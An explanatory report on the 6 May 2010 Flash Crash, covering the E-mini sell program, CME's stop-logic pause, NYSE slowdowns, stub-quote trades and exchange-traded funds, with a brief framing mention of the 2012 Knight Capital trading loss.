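# What contained the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital trading loss

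## How US markets worked in May 2010 and which safeguards were in place

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of US shares and share-index futures collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router at the broker Knight Capital built up about $6.65 billion of unintended positions in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. Neither event grew into a wider financial crisis. The possible reasons are the pauses built into exchanges, the cancelling of bad trades, Knight's own capital, the decisions people made on the day, and the fact that each program involved could do only one narrow thing.

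The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the share markets. Twelve days after the Flash Crash, their staffs published a first joint account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which is the main source for the rules in force on the day of the crash. All times below are New York time.

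### How a sale moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each product it trades: a list of the prices at which some traders are waiting to buy and of the higher prices at which others are waiting to sell. The product that matters most for 6 May is the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its value is $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so with the index at 1,100 one contract stands for $55,000 of shares. Its price moves in steps of a quarter of a point. Suppose that the buying side of the book looks like this (the quantities are invented):

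| Price offered by buyers | Contracts they want |
|---|---|
| 1,100.00 | 300 |
| 1,099.75 | 400 |
| 1,099.50 | 500 |
| 1,099.25 | 500 |
| 1,099.00 | 500 |

A trader sends in a market order to sell 800 contracts, which means selling at whatever price is available. The first 300 go to the buyers at 1,100.00, the next 400 to those at 1,099.75 and the last 100 to those at 1,099.50. The price has dropped half a point, and 400 buy orders remain at 1,099.50.

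The right-hand column is the market depth. If nine in ten of those buyers withdraw, the same five prices hold orders for only 220 contracts. The 800-contract sale then uses up all of them and continues at lower prices. If each lower price also holds 50 contracts, the sale ends at 1,096.00. The price falls eight times as far, although the seller's order is the same. High volume is therefore a poor sign that a market can absorb a large order. As the CFTC and SEC staffs observed of 6 May, volume can be very high while orders use up the bids at many prices.

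Stop-loss orders make a price fall worse. An investor who fears a fall leaves an instruction to sell if the price drops to a set level. In the earlier example of the full book, one holder might have left a stop-loss order for 600 contracts at 1,099.50 and another might have left one for 500 at 1,099.25. The 800-contract sale brings the price to 1,099.50 and triggers the first order. Those 600 contracts use up the 400 remaining buy orders there and take 200 more at 1,099.25, which triggers the second order and pushes the price to 1,099.00. The price has fallen a full point instead of half a point, and 1,100 of the 1,900 contracts sold came from orders left in advance, not from decisions made that afternoon.

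In the stock market, a common kind of stop-loss order became a market order once triggered, with no lower limit on the price the seller might get. On CME's futures market, it became an order with a minimum price, by default three points below the trigger price. A futures seller could therefore fail to find a buyer, but could not sell at an absurdly low price.

### How a fall passes from futures to shares

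On the evening of 5 May, the outstanding E-mini contracts were worth about $152 billion, roughly 1 percent of the value of all US shares. Yet the E-mini's price usually moves before share prices do. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, explained to a House subcommittee that an investor who thinks shares in general are overpriced can sell one future far more easily than 500 separate shares.

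Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets, spread selling from one market to another. Leaving interest and dividends aside, a future and the shares in its index should have the same price. Suppose heavy selling pushes the E-mini down to 1,095 while the shares still trade at prices that put the index at 1,100. An arbitrageur buys one contract and sells $55,000 worth of the shares. Once the two prices converge, at whatever level, the arbitrageur has made five points, or $250, less costs. The purchase supports the price of the future and the sale pushes down the price of the shares, even though the original seller never traded a share. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, described arbitrageurs carrying the disruption of 6 May to other trading venues within minutes.

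None of this shows where a fall began. Schapiro said that share prices followed the E-mini down on 6 May, but that something unusual in individual shares could have prompted somebody to sell futures. CME Group, which owns the exchange, also stressed in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) that futures ordinarily lead shares. It published the paper four days after the crash, when it had an obvious interest in clearing its own market of blame.

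Much of the buying and selling in both markets came from high-frequency traders. The term has no settled definition. Schapiro listed five traits that people usually attribute to such firms:

- very fast programs that generate and send orders;
- computers placed next to the exchange's own;
- positions held for very short times;
- many orders cancelled soon after the firm has sent them;
- a book as close to empty as possible at the end of the day.

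Estimates of high-frequency trading firms' share of US stock trading often came to half or more. In ordinary conditions, many of these firms add depth to the market by keeping both buy and sell orders on the book and earning the small difference in price. But a firm that wants to hold almost nothing can absorb a large sale only briefly, because it soon has to sell what it bought to somebody else. No rule required traders in the E-mini to keep offering to buy, and some high-frequency firms trading shares were equally free to stop. Schapiro also pointed out that these firms compete on speed, while every check they write into their trading code slows it down, a tension that is relevant to Knight as well.

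### What a clearing house guarantees

Either party to a trade may fail before meeting its obligations. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither depends on the other staying solvent. CME owns the clearing house for the E-mini, while shares and options have their own clearing bodies.

The clearing house settles gains and losses on futures at least once a day. At the end of the session, it sets a price for each contract, collects cash from the members whose positions have lost money and pays it to those whose positions have gained. If the E-mini drops 50 points, each contract costs its holder $2,500, and a clearing member holding 10,000 of them owes $25 million. If that member cannot pay, the clearing house still owes the $25 million to the members whose positions gained. The clearing house deals only with its members, mostly large brokers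 and banks, and everyone else must trade through one of them.

A clearing house also requires deposits against future losses, and it can raise them after a day of large price swings. A crash that ends by the afternoon can therefore lead to a second demand for cash the next morning, which is one reason closing prices alone don't show how dangerous the crash was.

### Containment and contagion

Containment here means anything that kept the harm smaller than it would otherwise have been. It can take three forms. The first is to stop the bad trading while it is happening, as CME's computers did on 6 May when they paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The second is to reverse the results afterwards. That evening the stock exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices far from the market, in 286 securities by Schapiro's early count. The third is for someone to absorb the loss so that it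 does not spread. Knight's trades in 2012 stood, and the loss fell first on Knight's own capital.

Judging whether a safeguard contained the harm requires knowing whether it was in force on the day, whether it acted, whether the harm ended there, and whether the harm would have ended anyway. The last question is the hardest to answer, because prices that have fallen for no good reason tend to attract buyers whether or not anyone pauses the market. A safeguard may therefore have operated at about the time things improved without causing the improvement.

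Systemic contagion is the spread of losses or failures from one firm or market to others through unpaid obligations, forced sales or withdrawn funding. A fall in many prices at once is not in itself contagion, because arbitrage produces such falls every day and everyone involved may still pay what they owe. It is still the first sign to look for, since it creates losses that might go unpaid. Much stronger evidence would be a clearing member's default, lenders refusing to renew a firm's loans, or customers and trading partners taking their business away. The remaining sign is damage that lasts past the close, when the clearing houses collect payment.

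US markets had a near miss in October 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23 percent on Monday the 19th. By midday on Tuesday, sellers so outnumbered buyers that trading had halted in many individual shares, and major options and futures exchanges had suspended business without coordinating. The CFTC and SEC staffs credit a rally that afternoon with averting wider financial trouble. No planned safeguard had taken effect, but the presidential task force that studied the episode said the disorder had served as improvised circuit breakers. It recommended designing proper ones in advance.

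### The safeguards in force on 6 May 2010

CME had several safeguards of its own for the E-mini. It refused any single order above 2,000 contracts, worth $110 million with the index at 1,100, and rejected orders priced more than 12 points from the last trade. These rules catch typing errors well but do little against a steady sale in small pieces, because the average E-mini trade was about six contracts and the 12-point band moved down with the price. CME also had its stop logic, the function behind the five-second pause, which acts when waiting stop-loss orders would push the price too far at once. It also had fixed price limits, which forbid trades below a certain level but leave the market open. CME Group's *Stock Index Price Limits Revised* (2010), a notice of 1 April, had set the first limit for the E-mini at 110 points.

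Shares had less protection than futures, and it varied between trading venues. A futures contract trades on one exchange, which can pause all trading in it, but a share trades on dozens of venues. The New York Stock Exchange could slow its own trading in a falling share, but by 2009 it handled only about a quarter of the trading in the companies listed there. Exchanges could cancel clearly wrong trades afterwards. No rule yet paused a single share across all venues. The first such pause came in June 2010, and the price bands known as limit up-limit down did not arrive until 2013.

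One safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, did cover shares, options and stock index futures together. The exchanges had adopted it in October 1988 in response to the 1987 crash. By 2010 it had halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. that day the Dow was down 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell rapidly again, and at 3:30 p.m. the loss reached 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The breaker was in force and it acted, but the first halt did not end the fall, and the second ended it only by stopping trading for the day, which shows why the four questions are worth asking separately. Exchanges and regulators later agreed that the Dow's loss of about 7 percent had not justified an early close, and in 1998 they raised the thresholds and made a halt late in the day less likely.

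The revised rules were still in force in May 2010. They were based on the Dow's percentage fall from the previous day's close, and the New York Stock Exchange converted the percentages into points at the start of each quarter. The figures in brackets are for the second quarter of 2010 and come from CME Group's notice.

| Fall in the Dow | Time at which the Dow reached it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,050 points) | before 2:00 p.m. | one-hour halt |
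| 10% | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | half-hour halt |
| 10% | 2:30 p.m. or later | no halt |
| 20% (2,150 points) | before 1:00 p.m. | two-hour halt |
| 20% | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | one-hour halt |
| 20% | 2:00 p.m. or later | closed for the day |
| 30% (3,200 points) | any time | closed for the day |

By Schapiro's figures, the Dow reached its low of 9,872.57 at 2:47 p.m. on 6 May, 995.55 points, or 9.16 percent, below the previous close. CME Group gave the fall as 1,010.14 points. Both figures are some 40 to 55 points short of the first circuit-breaker threshold, a 10 percent fall, but after 2:30 p.m. reaching that threshold would not have halted trading. The next threshold was more than 1,100 points below the day's low, so any halt at 2:47 p.m. had to come from an individual exchange's rules. If the same fall had come an hour earlier and gone slightly further, all US trading in shares, options and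 stock index futures would have stopped for an hour.

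## 6 May 2010: the fall in stock index futures and the five-second pause

Share prices had been sliding since the morning of 6 May on news of the Greek debt crisis. By early afternoon, buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from about $6 billion to about $2.65 billion, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures-trade publication FOW. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. It was hedging shares it already owned, so that gains on the futures would make up for losses on the shares if the market fell further.

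The CFTC and SEC staffs described the program in their full findings of 30 September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote those findings at length in the earlier paper called *The Flash Crash*. All four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staffs took part of their account of the seller from the paper's first draft, so the findings and the paper are closer to one source than to two.

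The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute. It did so without regard to price or time, so it would neither slow down if the price dropped nor spread the sale over the afternoon.

### How the 9 percent rule sped up the selling

A seller who ties sales to volume sells slowly in a quiet market and quickly in a busy one. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of volume requires about 833,000 contracts of total trading. The E-mini traded a little over 2.2 million contracts on an average day in 2009, according to figures CME Group's chairman gave the Senate (Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). On such a day the sale would have taken hours, because it needed more than a third of the day's trading. On 6 May the market reached the required volume in about twenty minutes. CFTC and SEC staff had noted in May that this seller and others had carried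 out hedges on a similar scale before.

CME Group published the E-mini's volume in five-minute blocks. The last two columns below apply the program's rule to each block.

| Five minutes from | Contracts traded | 9 percent of that | Implied sales per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | 73,880 | 6,649 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 | 161,723 | 14,555 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 | 247,653 | 22,289 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 | 276,094 | 24,848 | 4,970 |
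| 2:50 | 205,188 | 18,467 | 3,693 |

The rule more than tripled the pace of selling between the first block and the third, as the price began to drop steeply. A person might have waited because of that drop, but the program responded only to volume. It sent more sell orders as trading increased, CNNMoney (2010) reported from the staffs' findings.

The first three blocks imply sales of 43,493 contracts, well above the roughly 35,000 that the program had actually sold by 2:45. Timing explains most of the gap. The program started two minutes into the first block, which brings the figure down to about 40,800. It also based its sales on the previous minute's volume, which is lower than the current minute's when volume is rising. If trading ran evenly within each block, this delay lowers the expected total further, to about 37,700. The rest of the gap may be due to the type of order. In the published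 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding by the economists Menkveld and Yueshen that half of the program's orders were limit orders. A limit order to sell executes only at a set price or higher, so it may go unfilled in a falling market.

The rule also created a loop, because the program's own sales led to further trading, which counted towards the next minute's volume. Suppose that other traders would exchange B contracts a minute in any case, and that each contract the program sells sets off m further trades as the buyer sells it on, or as stop-loss orders trigger. Then

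V(this minute) = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × V(previous minute)

With m at 4, the multiplier is 0.45 and volume settles at about 1.8 times B. Volume grows without limit only if m exceeds about ten. Volume more than tripled between the first block and the third, and m would have to be around seven for the loop alone to produce that increase. That is possible in a market full of firms that resell within seconds, but it seems likelier that the 9 percent rule produced only part of the increase and that the rest came from people and programs reacting independently to the fall.

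### Who bought the contracts

The program's first buyers included high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, as well as investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts while selling individual shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. On the timing used above, the program had sold about 17,000 contracts by 2:40, when the E-mini still stood at 1,113. Five and a half minutes later, it reached its low of 1,056. That 57-point drop is 5.1 percent, the same figure that Kirilenko and colleagues give for the whole period from 2:32 to 2:45:28, so nearly all of the decline came in the last five and a half minutes.

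One explanation is that the quickest buyers had reached the limit of what they were prepared to hold. The published paper tests this with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues classed an account as an intermediary if it met three conditions on the days before the crash:

- it traded at least ten contracts on one of those days;
- its position at the close averaged no more than 5 percent of its daily volume;
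- its position during the day strayed from the closing one by no more than 0.5 percent of that volume, on a measure that averages over every minute.

The 16 busiest of these accounts were labelled high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. During the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500, while the program had 75,000 to sell.

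Both the high-frequency traders and the market makers bought as the price fell. Shortly before the pause, however, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had taken on, and the price dropped further as they sold. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. For the high-frequency traders, they found no significant difference between the fall on 6 May and ordinary trading, but the market makers' pattern changed. The high-frequency traders' normal habits were enough to hasten a fall, since on the three days before the crash they already made 55 percent of the aggressive sales just before the best buying price dropped a step, against 34 percent of aggressive sales at other times.

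Other traders had to take the contracts that the intermediaries could not hold. The paper's "fundamental" traders are accounts that end the day with a sizeable net position, as a pension fund or mutual fund might. During the fall, the sellers in this class sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers in it bought. Most of that excess went to a mixed group that included the arbitrageurs, who could hold more contracts because they were selling shares against them. Those share sales moved the selling pressure into the stock market.

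The excess is close to the 35,000 contracts that the program sold in the same period. This doesn't show that there would have been almost no excess without the program, because the other traders would have faced different prices and acted differently, but it does bear on an objection from the exchange. In its reply to the regulators' findings, CME Group (2010) pointed out that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. Those figures are reasonable, but the program was very large relative to the number of contracts traders were willing to keep, which is a better measure of pressure than volume. If five firms pass one contract along in turn, volume rises by five while the number of contracts that need a lasting owner stays at one.

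In 2015 prosecutors and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. They alleged that his sell orders had contributed materially to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim using millisecond records of the order book that covered ten price levels on each side. In the hour before the crash, sell orders had piled up at prices some way from the market, which fits the accusation. But on the sample days they studied, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the market price had little or no relation to later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the sell program, in a market already under strain, was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to the distant orders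 and withdrawn.

### The last half-second

By 2:45:28, buy orders in the whole order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. At a price of 1,056, those contracts were worth about $55 million. If nobody had added new buy orders, the sell program alone could have used them all up in about fifteen seconds at the pace it had then reached.

Duffy told the Senate how the E-mini reached its low. At 2:45:27 it was trading just under 1,070. Several traders sold, taking the price to 1,062, which triggered a stop-loss order for 150 contracts. Filling that order drove the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more stop-loss orders, the last of which were filled at 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts was waiting at that price, and filling it took the price to 1,056, where more stop-loss orders would have been triggered.

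In all, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), by CME Group's chief executive, adds that the last six points took five milliseconds and about 400 contracts, all from stop-loss orders. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, about 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best price on each side. With that many waiting, a sale of 1,100 contracts moves the price by two or three steps of a quarter point, but this one moved it by 51 steps. For a fraction of a millisecond, the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell were 6.5 points apart, instead of the normal quarter point.

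CME's order-size cap and price band let this run of small, valid orders through, and the price had not fallen far enough to reach the daily limit.

### How stop logic works

CME will not cancel an E-mini trade made within six points of the prevailing price, which it calls the no-bust range. Stop logic uses the same range. If triggered stop-loss orders would trade at prices beyond it, the exchange's computer stops matching orders before those trades take place. On 6 May, the chain of stop-loss orders had begun at 1,062 and reached 1,056, six points lower, and more orders were about to trigger when the computer stopped matching at 2:45:28.

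The contract then entered what CME calls a reserve state. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could trade. They could not enter market orders, so any new seller had to name a lowest acceptable price. A reserve state lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, depending on the contract. For the E-mini it was 5 seconds during the regular trading day and 10 seconds outside it. Five seconds was a thousand times as long as the last six points of the fall had taken, so programs that wanted to buy at these prices had time to send orders before any more of the waiting sell orders went through.

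Trading resumes with the same auction procedure that opens the market each day. The auction gathers buy and sell orders and then trades them together at a single price, instead of letting each sell order work its way down the book. If the orders in the book after five seconds would not produce a trade within six points of the last one, the rules extended the pause by another five seconds. On 6 May the first five seconds were enough, and at 2:45:33 the auction matched 1,753 contracts at 1,056.75, three-quarters of a point above the low.

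Stop logic had paused futures trading before. The CFTC and SEC staffs list 29 activations in CME's stock index futures from 2007 to 6 May 2010, of which 14 were in the E-mini. Eighteen of the 29 came in 2008, the year of the financial crisis, and the staffs suggest that market conditions then may have resembled those of 6 May. The times in their list weaken the comparison, because only two of the 18 activations in 2008 fell within regular US trading hours. The others came in the evening, overnight or in the early morning, when the stock market is shut and so few people are trading futures that a modest order can set off a chain of stop-loss orders. An activation in mid-afternoon, on one of the E-mini's busiest days up to then, was much rarer. Stop logic also paused trading in yen and pound futures on 6 May.

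### Selling into the rise

After the auction the E-mini rose more than 40 points in three minutes, to 1,097. By 3:08, 23 minutes after the low, it had gained 6.4 percent and was back near its level before the drop.

The price recovered while the large seller's program was still selling. The program had sold roughly 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes afterward, finishing at about 2:51. It therefore sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, and more than twice as fast, at roughly 7,000 a minute compared with about 2,700 before. The limit orders may again be the reason, since sell orders that went unfilled as the price fell would have filled quickly as it rose. During the recovery, the program's share of trading volume was above the roughly 9 percent that the CFTC and SEC staffs calculated for the full nineteen minutes.

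The other large sellers did not stop either. From 2:30 to 2:45, the ten largest net sellers sold a net 72,186 contracts. From 2:46 to 3:00, the ten largest in that period sold a net 67,544, only about 6 percent fewer. Prices collapsed in the first period and rallied in the second even though selling by these accounts was nearly the same, so the difference must lie mainly with the buyers, who would buy only at ever lower prices before the pause but bid the price up afterwards.

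The order book recovered only gradually. When trading resumed, the number of contracts on offer was still very low, although buy and sell orders were roughly in balance again. After the pause, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened to an average of about 11 steps in the worst second, and it did not return to the usual one step until 2:50:40. Several of the most active traders told the CFTC that some of their accounts had stopped trading within seconds of the pause and resumed only later. Economists still dispute whether the pause caused prices to turn. In the stock market, which had no such mechanism, some shares kept falling for minutes after the E-mini had begun to rise.

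## 6 May 2010: why individual stocks kept falling after the pause

The E-mini started to rise as soon as trading resumed at 2:45:33, but shares in the household goods company Procter & Gamble kept falling for another 102 seconds, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture for another 141. Procter & Gamble lost more than a third of its price, and Accenture traded at one cent. The table below compares both shares with the E-mini. Most of the share prices and times come from the May report by the CFTC and SEC staffs, and the times when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its trading come from CME Group. Accenture's finance chief gave the company's share prices at 2:40 and 2:46, as reported in Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash*.

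| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:40 | E-mini at 1,113, Procter & Gamble at about $61.65, Accenture at $41.01 |
| 2:44 | Procter & Gamble begins its steep fall |
| 2:45:28 | E-mini reaches its low of 1,056 and CME pauses it for five seconds |
| 2:45:52 | NYSE slows trading in Procter & Gamble |
| 2:46 | Accenture at $38 |
| 2:46:10 | NYSE slows trading in Accenture |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 |
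| 2:47:47 | Best price offered by buyers of Accenture is about $30 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent, and does so until 2:48:01 |
| about 2:48:15 | Procter & Gamble back above $60 |
| about 2:48:30 | E-mini at 1,097 |

The staffs doubted early reports that one huge trade in Procter & Gamble had caused the whole crash, because the share began its steep fall about four minutes after the market did. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 20 May, Richard Ketchum, the head of the brokers' regulator FINRA, also testified that about 20 of the most active firms had found no trading errors of their own (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010).

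### How far shares fell

Shares generally hit their lows later than futures did. Of the 30 companies in the Dow, 29 hit their low at or after the second in which futures trading resumed, typically about 40 seconds after it. McDonald's bottomed at 2:47:53, later than Procter & Gamble, but was then only 3.4 percent below its 2:40 price. IBM dropped from $122 to $116 in two minutes and was back at $120 by 2:48. The delay alone does not explain why a minority of shares fell so much further than the rest.

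About 86 percent of US-listed securities never traded as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. The other 14 percent did, and roughly 200 securities lost almost their entire value for a moment. The staffs also sorted individual trades by price. Of those between 2:40 and 3:00, about five million took place below the security's 2:40 price:

| Distance below the 2:40 price | Trades |
|---|---|
| up to 10% | 4,912,125 |
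| 10 to 20% | 63,890 |
| 20 to 30% | 12,923 |
| 30 to 40% | 6,112 |
| 40 to 90% | 7,164 |
| 90 to 100% | 11,510 |

More trades took place at a loss of over 90 percent than at losses of 40 to 90 percent. Many prices fell almost directly from a believable level to nearly nothing, which suggests that the order book had no real buyers in between. Steady selling into a thin but continuous order book would have produced the most trades at moderate losses and progressively fewer at larger ones. In the 11,510 trades in the last row, sellers received about $558,000 for about 3.6 million shares, or 16 cents a share.

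### The New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns

The NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trading, called a liquidity replenishment point. When a stock's price moved far enough, the exchange switched that stock from automatic matching to a manual auction to give buyers time to arrive. The exchange still accepted orders and displayed a price, but nobody could trade at that price immediately, and other venues were free to ignore it.

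Larry Leibowitz, the chief operating officer of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate Banking Committee that a typical day had 100 to 200 slowdowns, each lasting seconds at most. On 6 May, the number of securities with a slowdown of more than one second began to climb after 1:00 p.m. It passed 200 between 2:00 and 2:30 and reached about 1,000 between 2:30 and 3:00, nearly a third of all securities listed on the exchange.

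Leibowitz compared the slowdowns to CME's pause. The comparison has a weakness, because a seller of Accenture, unlike a seller of the E-mini, could sell on other venues. Eric Noll, an executive at the rival exchange Nasdaq, testified that Nasdaq and other markets had bypassed the NYSE when sending orders, and that even NYSE Arca, the NYSE's all-electronic sister exchange, had stopped sending orders there.

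In May, the CFTC and SEC staffs described two possible effects of the NYSE slowdowns and did not choose between them. The slowdowns may have made the declines worse by sending sell orders to venues with fewer buyers, where they could not immediately reach the buy orders waiting at the NYSE. They may instead have drawn in extra buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

The timing for Procter & Gamble and Accenture fits the view that the slowdowns did harm, since both shares reached their lows more than a minute after the NYSE slowed trading in them. CME Group added 3M, the industrial manufacturer, as a third case, but its own figures put 3M's slowdown at 2:50:36, nearly five minutes after the share's low of $67.98. Unless that time is a misprint, 3M had lost 18 percent before the exchange slowed trading in it.

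To support the more favorable interpretation, Leibowitz said that the NYSE itself had no trades to cancel and won a larger share of trading than usual during the crash. The staffs' figures confirm the larger share, which rose from about 12 percent of all trades before 2:40 to over 14 percent afterwards. The lack of cancelled trades is weaker evidence than it seems, because a slowed exchange avoids trades at absurd prices on its own books, but orders that go elsewhere can still be filled at such prices.

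Neither reading can explain most of the extreme falls. Exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities, and nearly 83 percent of these did not trade on the NYSE. Leibowitz said that shares listed elsewhere had fared far worse, but funds listed on NYSE Arca account for almost all of the difference. By the staffs' counts, exchanges cancelled trades in 1.7 percent of the securities listed on the NYSE and 1.4 percent of those listed on Nasdaq, which had no such slowdowns. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different kinds of company, but it gives little sign that the slowdowns helped or hurt many shares.

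### Self-help against NYSE Arca

US rules normally require an exchange to send an order on to another exchange that is showing a better price. If the other exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, the first may declare "self-help" and stop sending it orders. Nasdaq declared self-help against NYSE Arca at 2:37, and its smaller sister exchange did the same at 2:38, shortly before the steep fall.

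The two companies disagreed about the reason. Noll said Arca had communication problems, at least with Nasdaq. Leibowitz said Arca's systems and links had all been working and that he still could not explain the declaration. A third exchange, BATS, declared self-help at 2:47. Leibowitz said the cause was orders priced outside Arca's permitted range, and that a phone call resolved the issue.

The declarations probably mattered less than their timing suggests. They bound only the exchanges that made them, and the CFTC and SEC staffs knew of no broker or other exchange that had cut off Arca before the main indexes reached their lows. Traders who wanted Arca's prices could still send orders there directly. Arca handled about 15 percent of all trades in both the twenty minutes before 2:40 and the twenty minutes after. Particular securities could still have suffered a serious loss, and the staffs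 wondered about exchange-traded funds, since almost all of them had their main listing on Arca.

### Trading firms' own pauses and retail orders

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their programs to stop trading when a price moved too far or losses passed a limit. A person then had to decide whether to resume. According to the staffs' full findings of September 2010, many firms' programs paused in this way after the drop in the E-mini. The firms had to assess whether their price data were accurate, their own systems had failed, or some disaster had occurred they had not yet heard about. Some then offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market altogether. Ketchum told the Senate Banking Committee that programmers design trading computers to withdraw from what they do not understand, and that traders need time to establish that the world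 has not ended.

Such a pause is prudent for a single firm, which would otherwise keep buying on data that may be wrong. But when many firms use similar thresholds, they stop buying together. If ten firms supply most of the buy orders in a share and each stops after a 5 percent fall, nearly all the buyers leave at once, and the next seller finds an almost empty order book. The pauses protected the firms' capital but made the fall in some shares worse.

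One set of figures in the May report seems to show that large firms stayed in the market, but it is weak evidence. The ten firms that supplied the most buy and sell orders on each exchange collectively supplied more as volume rose at about 2:40. However, the exchanges picked those firms by their activity on 6 May itself, which favors firms that stayed. The figures also combine all shares and leave out prices, so the total would not show whether a firm bought heavily in IBM but abandoned Accenture. The CFTC and SEC staffs themselves noted reports that some large firms had withdrawn.

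Orders from small investors added to the selling on the exchanges. Normally, most such orders never reach an exchange, because a broker passes them to a wholesale firm that buys or sells the shares itself. According to the September findings, many of these firms sent most or all of their customers' orders to the exchanges instead. Some kept filling customers' buy orders themselves but sent the sell orders to the exchanges.

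The trade counts in the May report show how large the shift may have been. Off-exchange trades fell from 22.5 percent of all trades in the twenty minutes before 2:40 to about 15 percent in the twenty minutes after. If the earlier percentage had held, roughly 545,000 more trades would have taken place off the exchanges. The wholesale firms do not account for all of the change, because off-exchange trades also include those on private trading venues. But the change came just as buyers on the exchanges were disappearing.

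### Stop-loss orders and one-cent quotes

Many of the small investors' orders were stop-loss orders, usually with no minimum price. The May report raised the possibility that these orders had triggered one another in particular shares. The September findings confirmed that many of the stop-loss orders were among the sales that found few buyers, but this does not show how much of any one share's fall they caused.

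With no real buyers left, such an order could still be filled at a stub quote, a placeholder price at which a market maker never expected to trade. Some exchanges required market makers to display both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Normally, other traders offered better prices, so orders did not reach these quotes.

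Accenture's penny trades happened this way. Fortune's *FAQ* (2010) counted 19 of them, each for 100 shares, all but one on the CBOE Stock Exchange, which handled only about one in a thousand US share trades around that time. The sellers received a total of $19 for 1,900 shares that would have been worth $72,200 at the $38 price of two minutes earlier. In the same second as some of these trades, other buyers were paying more than $30 a share. The penny trades occurred because sellers were willing to take any price and almost nobody was offering to buy, not because investors had decided that Accenture was worthless. Anyone who wanted to buy still had to pay something like a normal price.

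Exchanges later cancelled 7,416 trades made at five cents or less, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs. Short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, made up about 70 percent of these trades between 2:45 and 2:50 and 90 percent in the next five minutes. Nobody would choose to sell short at one cent, since the most the trade could earn is one cent a share. These orders must have gone out with no minimum price or with one that was plainly too low.

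Trading on BATS gives a rough idea of how much stub quotes mattered. BATS handled over 16 percent of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 but only 5 percent of those that exchanges cancelled. The staffs suggested this might be because BATS did not renew stub quotes once orders had used them up. Sales that would otherwise have failed went through at one cent because of stub quotes, though the quotes did not cause buyers to withdraw.

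The same thing happened in reverse at the auction house Sotheby's. Its shares were at about $32 at 2:00, and at 2:57:08 some of them traded at $99,999.9999.

### Exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of assets, often the shares in an index, and its own shares trade like those of a company. Exchanges later cancelled trades in 27 percent of the funds traded on 6 May, compared with 1.4 percent of other securities. The funds made up about a tenth of the securities traded that day but 70 percent of those with cancelled trades.

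A fund that owns hundreds of shares normally falls about as far as those shares do, because arbitrage links their prices. If the fund's price drops below the value of its holdings, a market maker buys the fund and sells the holdings, or futures, against it. On 6 May, market makers could not be sure what the holdings were worth or at what price they could sell them. The NYSE's slowdowns may have hurt funds indirectly, since a fund listed on Arca might own dozens of shares whose NYSE prices nobody could trade on immediately.

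The pattern of losses supports this explanation. Funds that held bonds mostly escaped, and none of the ten run by the bond manager PIMCO had cancelled trades. An ordinary lack of trading interest explains the damage less well, because exchanges cancelled trades in 16 percent of the smallest quarter of funds, compared with 31 percent of the rest. The CFTC and SEC staffs were also considering, as possible causes, small investors' stop-loss orders and sales by institutions that used funds to leave the market quickly.

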